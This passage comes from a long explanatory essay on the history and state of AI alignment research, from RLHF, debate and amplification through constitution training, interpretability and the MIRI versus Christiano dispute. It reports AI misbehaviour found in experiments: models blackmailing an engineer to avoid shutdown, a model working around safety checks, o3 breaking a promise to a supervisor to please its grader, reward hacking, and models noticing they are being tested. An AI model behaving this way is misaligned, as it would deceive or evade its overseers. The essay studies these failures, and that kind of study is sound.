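- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits from the office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

The agenda assumes that future accidents will be larger versions of problems machine learning already has. Amodei and colleagues thought studying these problems was more productive than discussing extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and they suggested experiments. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and found aspects of those cases that the 2016 descriptions didn't cover.

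Christiano finished his PhD in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). That year Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an AI towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person watches two clips of the AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices:

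chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The AI then uses ordinary RL to earn high scores, while people keep comparing new clips.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the AI the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, which is why people have to keep giving feedback as the AI changes.

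The method draws heavily on the prosaic assumption. It treats RL as a component that engineers can replace with a better version, like the package called "capabilities" in Christiano's slides. This is how a technique for simulated robots could later help train chatbots.

### Amplification and debate

People can learn to compare backflips, but they can't easily tell which of two economic policies is better. OpenAI's two proposals from 2018 were meant for questions too hard for a person to judge.

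*Iterated amplification* starts with a person and a weak AI. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the AI, and combines the answers. Through training, the AI learns to produce the combined answer by itself. The AI is now slightly better, so the person and the new copies can handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. For example, the person might be able to find the main risks in a hundred-page design document without reading all of it.

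Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested this on five toy problems. One was to work out where a number ends up after up to 64 rounds of the same shuffle. A question about 64 rounds can be split into two questions about 32, and so on. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the right answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a short program, rather than a person, split the questions. The experiment is good evidence that the training process works, but it doesn't show whether people can split up messy real problems. The AI was a transformer with small changes, so the method needed no new theory of intelligence.

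In *debate*, two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

They illustrate this with prime numbers. Say Alice claims to know how many primes there are below one million. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice and Bob keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without having to count the primes.

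The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that could see just six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59 to 89 percent when two AIs argued by choosing those pixels. This is encouraging but weak evidence about debates in words, because the AIs could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. Debate builds on a known method called self-play, in which an AI improves by competing against itself. AlphaZero learned Go this way, and in debate a human judge replaces the rules of Go in deciding who wins.

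### Eleven proposals by 2020

By May 2020, researchers had combined these ideas in many ways. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared them using four questions:

- **Outer alignment:** would people be happy with an AI that really pursued the training objective?
- **Inner alignment:** does training produce an AI that pursues that objective, and not some other goal that happened to earn a good score?
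- **Training competitiveness:** could a leading developer afford the method without losing its lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished AI do the jobs people want AGI for?

Five of the 11 proposals used amplification, and one used debate. Most proposals combined a way to train the AI with a way to check it for deception. The simplest was to train agents with RL in a world that rewards cooperation, then inspect them with tools that show what is happening inside the network. Hubinger worried that an agent might follow instructions only because that helped it gain resources. He thought inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a slightly wrong goal, but probably not one that was actively trying to fool the tools.

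The overview also shows how far the prosaic assumption had spread. It covers only proposals for "the current machine learning paradigm" and explicitly excludes attempts to find a safer foundation for AI, such as MIRI's. Christiano had to argue for this restriction in 2016, but four years later Hubinger could use it to set the scope of his overview.

### Training against written principles

One simple approach, which was not among Hubinger's proposals, is to write down how an AI should behave and train it to follow the document. Anthropic introduced a version of this in December 2022. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model also did some of the work of comparing answers that people had done before.

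Anthropic now has a much longer document, called Claude's constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on it. The model is first trained on AI-written documents and stories about the constitution, much as in pre-training. It is then trained on examples of good answers to difficult questions, and finally with RL on a varied set of tasks.

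Their experiments tested whether older Claude models would do things like blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid a shutdown. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The best data consisted of advice to *users* who faced an ethical dilemma, and it worked as well as 28 times as much data about the AI's own dilemmas. The most important step in producing this data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

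This method depends heavily on the kind of AI that companies ended up building. A network trained only to play Go couldn't learn anything from a constitution, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of writing about ethics.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is doing from its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a passage. They might find a pattern that appears mostly when the passage is about an exam or a test. They can then look for the pattern in conversations, or add it to the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

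Soares wanted to replace gradient descent with something transparent. Interpretability researchers instead accept opaque networks and try to understand them after training. Their work makes sense if AGI will be a similar network, but much of it might be wasted otherwise.

Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted more modest aims. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim to understand fully how networks work, but now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable check. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

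### What companies use in 2026

| Method | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning from preferences | In use, alongside other kinds of training |
| Written principles | In use at Anthropic |
| Interpretability | In use for testing and investigating models |
| Amplification | Not known to be in use in its 2018 form |
| Debate | Still a research project, with new rules |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, training towards Claude's constitution, and tests that examine the model's internals. Preference learning, which trains a model on choices like those the crowd workers make, is no longer enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved in their tests largely because nearly all of its preference learning used ordinary chats, in which the model couldn't take actions.

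A form of amplification may still be in use. Claude drafts an answer, rewrites it to fit the constitution, and is then trained on the result, so it learns to give straight away a better answer than its first attempt. This is close to the 2018 idea, except that the constitution replaces much of the person's role.

The rules of debate have changed because the original ones could demand an impossible amount of work from the honest side. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest AI can win in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, the honest AI might need 50², or 2,500, steps while its opponent uses 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) and *When Honesty is Not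 Enough in AI Debate* (2026) develop the theory further. Better rules may not help if the judge is the weak point, which is the concern of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

### Research on real models

In 2016 Christiano complained that alignment researchers didn't know what experiments to run. They now have far more experiments than they could run by hand. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on other models. It improved their scores on all ten kinds of failure it worked on, such as violations of privacy, without making them less capable.

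This has broadened what people call alignment research. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists building training data, testing models and managing the risks of unexpected behaviour. Some of this work resembles ordinary product development, and some resembles accident investigation. For instance, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the cases it monitored during internal use. The model was apparently trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal. Researchers could not have observed this behaviour in a toy problem about shuffled numbers.

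Researchers risk improving the measurements more than the models. After training on situations very similar to those in the blackmail tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic warns that the tests in its automated research are only proxies, and that it hasn't checked whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

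Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked a choice the model made to a belief that it was being tested, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

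## Can such AI be aligned, and would the work carry over to a different kind?

MIRI's leading researchers expected that even thousands of experiments on today's models would fail to make a superhuman one safe. They thought nobody could make an AI reliably safe without a theory of how it thinks, and training a network by gradient descent doesn't supply one. Christiano thought they were far too confident.

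### Why MIRI wanted a theory

The two sides agreed about much of the danger. They thought a highly intelligent AI could have a silly goal, such as making paperclips, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and deceive its operators. They also expected that patching one failure would usually lead to another.

MIRI's preferred approach resembled minimax, a classic method for playing chess. A minimax program evaluates each of its moves by assuming the opponent's best reply, then picks the move with the least bad result. People could have worked out this method by noticing how they think about games, so they can explain why the program chose a move. MIRI hoped to find a similar account of reasoning in general, so that programmers who built an AI on it could explain the AI's actions as steps a person might take to solve the same problem.

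A trained network doesn't come with such an explanation. If it learns to predict which mathematical statements are true, its developers have a useful tool, but they know no more than before about how one should reason without a proof. MIRI objected that this hides the confusion inside the network without resolving it.

This matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check. Astronomers still reach sound conclusions about galaxies nobody will ever visit, so some rules of reasoning must carry over from problems with feedback to problems without it. Developers might find an AI that uses such rules by training on small, checkable problems, but the AI might have goals of its own and do well on those problems only until it gets more power. Christiano mostly shared this worry and thought theory could help with it.

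### Christiano's replies

Showing that nobody can align prosaic AGI would require ruling out every method anyone might invent. Christiano compared this to showing that nobody can break into a particular computer system, which is also very hard because a single clever attack would refute the claim. He thought the arguments that prosaic AGI can't be aligned were nowhere near rigorous enough to justify confidence.

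Christiano also expected most technical problems to have either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one. For example, two networks trained to recognise animals in daytime photographs could agree about every daytime photograph but disagree about every one taken at night. Researchers couldn't tell from the training data which network was right, but they would know what extra information they needed. He wanted to alternate between proposing alignment methods and looking for obstacles that would defeat all of them.

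He thought finding such an obstacle would also be valuable. Developers would know they couldn't quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI, so everyone would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He doubted that AI researchers would seriously consider another way to build AI without strong evidence of this kind.

But the evidence might never be that clear. A safe superhuman AI almost certainly exists among all possible programs, so nobody is likely to prove that it's impossible. It might still take ten years longer to build than an unsafe one, because it needs more parts, more testing and better security. Researchers would then keep having partial successes, with no definite result to show that they should stop. Christiano's reply is a good reason not to be certain that alignment will fail, but it doesn't help much in judging whether anyone will succeed in time.

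### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI's 2016 work on machine learning was at most a partial concession to Christiano, because MIRI still assumed that aligning AGI would take deep new insights. Its later search for a transparent replacement for gradient descent didn't produce those insights, and by the end of 2020 MIRI acknowledged that this research had largely failed.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AIs rather than design them, that nobody can reliably choose what such an AI will want, and that countries should agree to stop the development of superintelligence.

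This is the kind of coordination Christiano said people would need if alignment proved infeasible. MIRI hasn't shown that alignment is infeasible, at least by his standard. Its lack of success suggests that a theory of intelligence is hard to find, which counts against MIRI's original plan but is only weak evidence about methods that don't need one. Someone who thinks the danger is large enough could still reasonably support a halt without proof that alignment is infeasible.

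### Does good behaviour spread beyond the training examples?

Researchers can now test part of the dispute. Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment by training can work only if good behaviour carries over to situations the model wasn't trained on.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on near-copies of their blackmail and sabotage tests carried over poorly to other situations, while training on less similar material carried over better. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

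They think the stories help because a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on its pre-training data, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of their tests, a Claude model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour was apparently tied to the Claude character.

The improvement also lasted through further RL, but those RL tasks were themselves meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would survive a long period of RL on code and science. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They also don't fully understand why documents work better than example conversations.

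### Pleasing the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied what RL does without any safety training. It focused on the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to do what they intend will act the same way as a model that aims only to score well with the grader.

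To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail the task.

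They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in the same RL run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leaders treat a broken promise as a serious failure, but it reasoned that the grader would only run the tests and broke its promise.

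The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, company leaders and a fictional European law changed much less. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the leaders or the users. The method correctly identified the first two, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

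This is strong evidence that RL *can* teach a model to put its grader ahead of its developers. But it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions tested had no safety training. It doesn't show how often OpenAI's released o3 behaves this way.

More varied training might help or hurt alignment. Kutasov and colleagues made their safety tasks more varied by adding tools and longer instructions, and the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical account of why traits spread during RL, which predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Both could be right, because variety favours whichever strategy keeps earning reward across the tasks, and a model could earn reward by being honest or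 by working out what each grader wants.

### What each side can claim

Christiano's side can argue that researchers have found real failures, measured them and reduced some of them without a theory of intelligence. In the 2025 essay where he called alignment unsolved, Hubinger thought that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person would be a close call, though he would probably pick Claude's. That comparison would not have made sense for any AI that existed in 2016.

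AI can also do some of the alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, compared Claude's training methods with those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Claude's best methods did better than the researchers' methods, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one Claude had practised on. *Alignment is not solved* argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher with human-level ability can too.

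MIRI's side can reply that Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, while MIRI worried mainly about questions whose answers nobody can check. An automated researcher that optimized for its grader's approval might produce alignment ideas that only looked convincing.

Developers also poorly understand how training produces the behaviour they see. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, tried to remove unwanted behaviour, including blackmail in a contrived test, by deleting examples from the training data. Deleting the answers to certain prompts didn't work, but replacing them with a different model's answers did. The behaviour was apparently spreading through examples that didn't obviously contain it.

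Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This account and the reported success with stories and documents come from the same company. They are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and some barely worked.

On this evidence, MIRI was too pessimistic if it expected training to produce only superficial good behaviour in every case. But the successes come from models that people can still test and correct. MIRI's prediction was mainly about models too capable for that, which no experiment has tested yet.

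### If AGI is a different kind of AI

Christiano thought alignment research on today's models would probably be useful even if AGI works in some other way. He argued that any AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers would have to deal with the problems those techniques cause anyway. He also thought that working on a concrete kind of AI was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone sure that at least one big idea was still missing.

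How much this helps depends on how much of the work carries over:

expected useful share = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI is prosaic, and *s* is the share of the work that remains useful if it isn't. Someone who puts *p* at 20 percent and *s* at 50 percent should expect 60 percent of the work to be useful. If *s* is only 10 percent, the expected share falls to 28 percent. *s* therefore matters a great deal to a sceptic about prosaic AGI.

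Byrnes would choose a low value. He expects AGI to use a learning algorithm like the brain's, and *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this would make it much harder to align. Today's language models get most of their abilities by imitating people. In his made-up example, a model's chance of proving a difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 percent after pre-training and 30 percent after all its RL, so pre-training supplies 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten of improvement. Models also pick up decent behaviour by imitation, because most people who act kindly in a text aren't secretly planning to betray someone.

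Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn about people without learning to be like them. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, and may also want to join the queue to fit in. An AI without social instincts would learn only the fact, and would queue only if that served its own goals. Those goals would come from its reward function, which programmers have to write as code. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that makes an AI value kindness for its own sake, and programs often find loopholes in much simpler reward functions. For example, one program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

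If he is right, the existing methods would carry over very unevenly. This is a rough guide:

| Work on today's models | What it relies on | Likely use for a brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles | A network that has already absorbed a lot of human writing | Little, at least early in training |
| Learning from human preferences | People who can judge what the AI does | Some, though the AI may learn to fool them |
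| Interpretability | Internal activity that researchers can record | Some of the tools, but few of the specific findings |
| Research on reward-seeking | An AI that learns from reward | Probably a lot, though the tests would need changing |

The last row supports Christiano's view. Byrnes's argument is largely about RL, and he accepts that language models become more like the AI he fears as more of their abilities come from RL. The experiments on o3 are a small example of that trend. Researchers who learn how to stop RL from producing a model that merely satisfies its grader would learn something relevant to both kinds of AI.

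### From a toy to superintelligence in 30 person-years

Even useful lessons take time to apply, and Byrnes doesn't expect there to be much. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. At the upper end, a team of 15 could do it in two years. Byrnes contrasts this with "AI 2027", which by his reading allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

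Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games. It is hard to design a program that can teach itself to play as well as a skilled person, but making it far better takes little extra work. A language model can become useful early by copying what people know, while an AI that has to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive for much longer. By the time it could do something language models can't, most of the research would be finished. Byrnes thinks the AI might become superintelligent before its developers had even released a product.

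That is a serious problem for Christiano's approach, because researchers would have almost no chance to try their methods on a weaker version first. Byrnes thinks they should study the brain's reward system now, while the dangerous algorithm is still unknown, rather than wait.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave several reasons to expect a slower change:

- A simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet it took many years of research to get them this far.
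- Developers would probably combine an early version of the new algorithm with language models or with imitation, so it would become useful sooner and improve more gradually.
- Early versions would be inefficient. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a huge cluster would train a weaker system that could do much of AI research.

Another commenter added that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. A third replied that this may not help engineers, since someone copying a steam engine piece by piece may get no movement until the last piece is in place.

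Byrnes doubts that imitation would help much. He argues that if Bob says something that makes no sense to Alice, she learns more by asking what he means than by automatically saying it herself. That is a fair point about how people learn, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't usefully combine imitation with RL. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, started by imitating human games and then improved through RL. The critics have the better case about the pace of research, because Byrnes has to assume both that the missing algorithm is simple and that almost none of it is useful until it is nearly complete.

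### Laws that count FLOP

Whether Byrnes is right about compute also affects regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

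Byrnes's AGI would fall far below both limits. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², or one five-hundredth of the European threshold. Byrnes expects developers to use about ten H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would complete that much computation in about two months, for about $28,000. They would take about 80 years to reach the European threshold.

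The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of what it can do. But officials would have to know that the model existed, and the law mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Byrnes doesn't expect such an AI to be on the market in time, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once the method was known.

The commenter who expects early versions to be inefficient would worry less about the thresholds. He suggests that the first AIs of the new kind to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. By his rough estimate, a lifetime takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so those AIs might need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both thresholds. In that case, the law would cover the first dangerous systems, but not later, more efficient ones that fell below the thresholds.

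Known methods are already making these laws less effective. McCandlish's disclosure implies that most of this year's Claude models fall below California's threshold, even though some of them advanced the frontier. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, which is below the European threshold too.

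Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a much lower limit in their book. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That would cover Byrnes's ten H100s but not a computer with one gaming card, so they also want to stop people from publishing research on more efficient AI. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict small experiments and published papers that discussing it is a waste of time.
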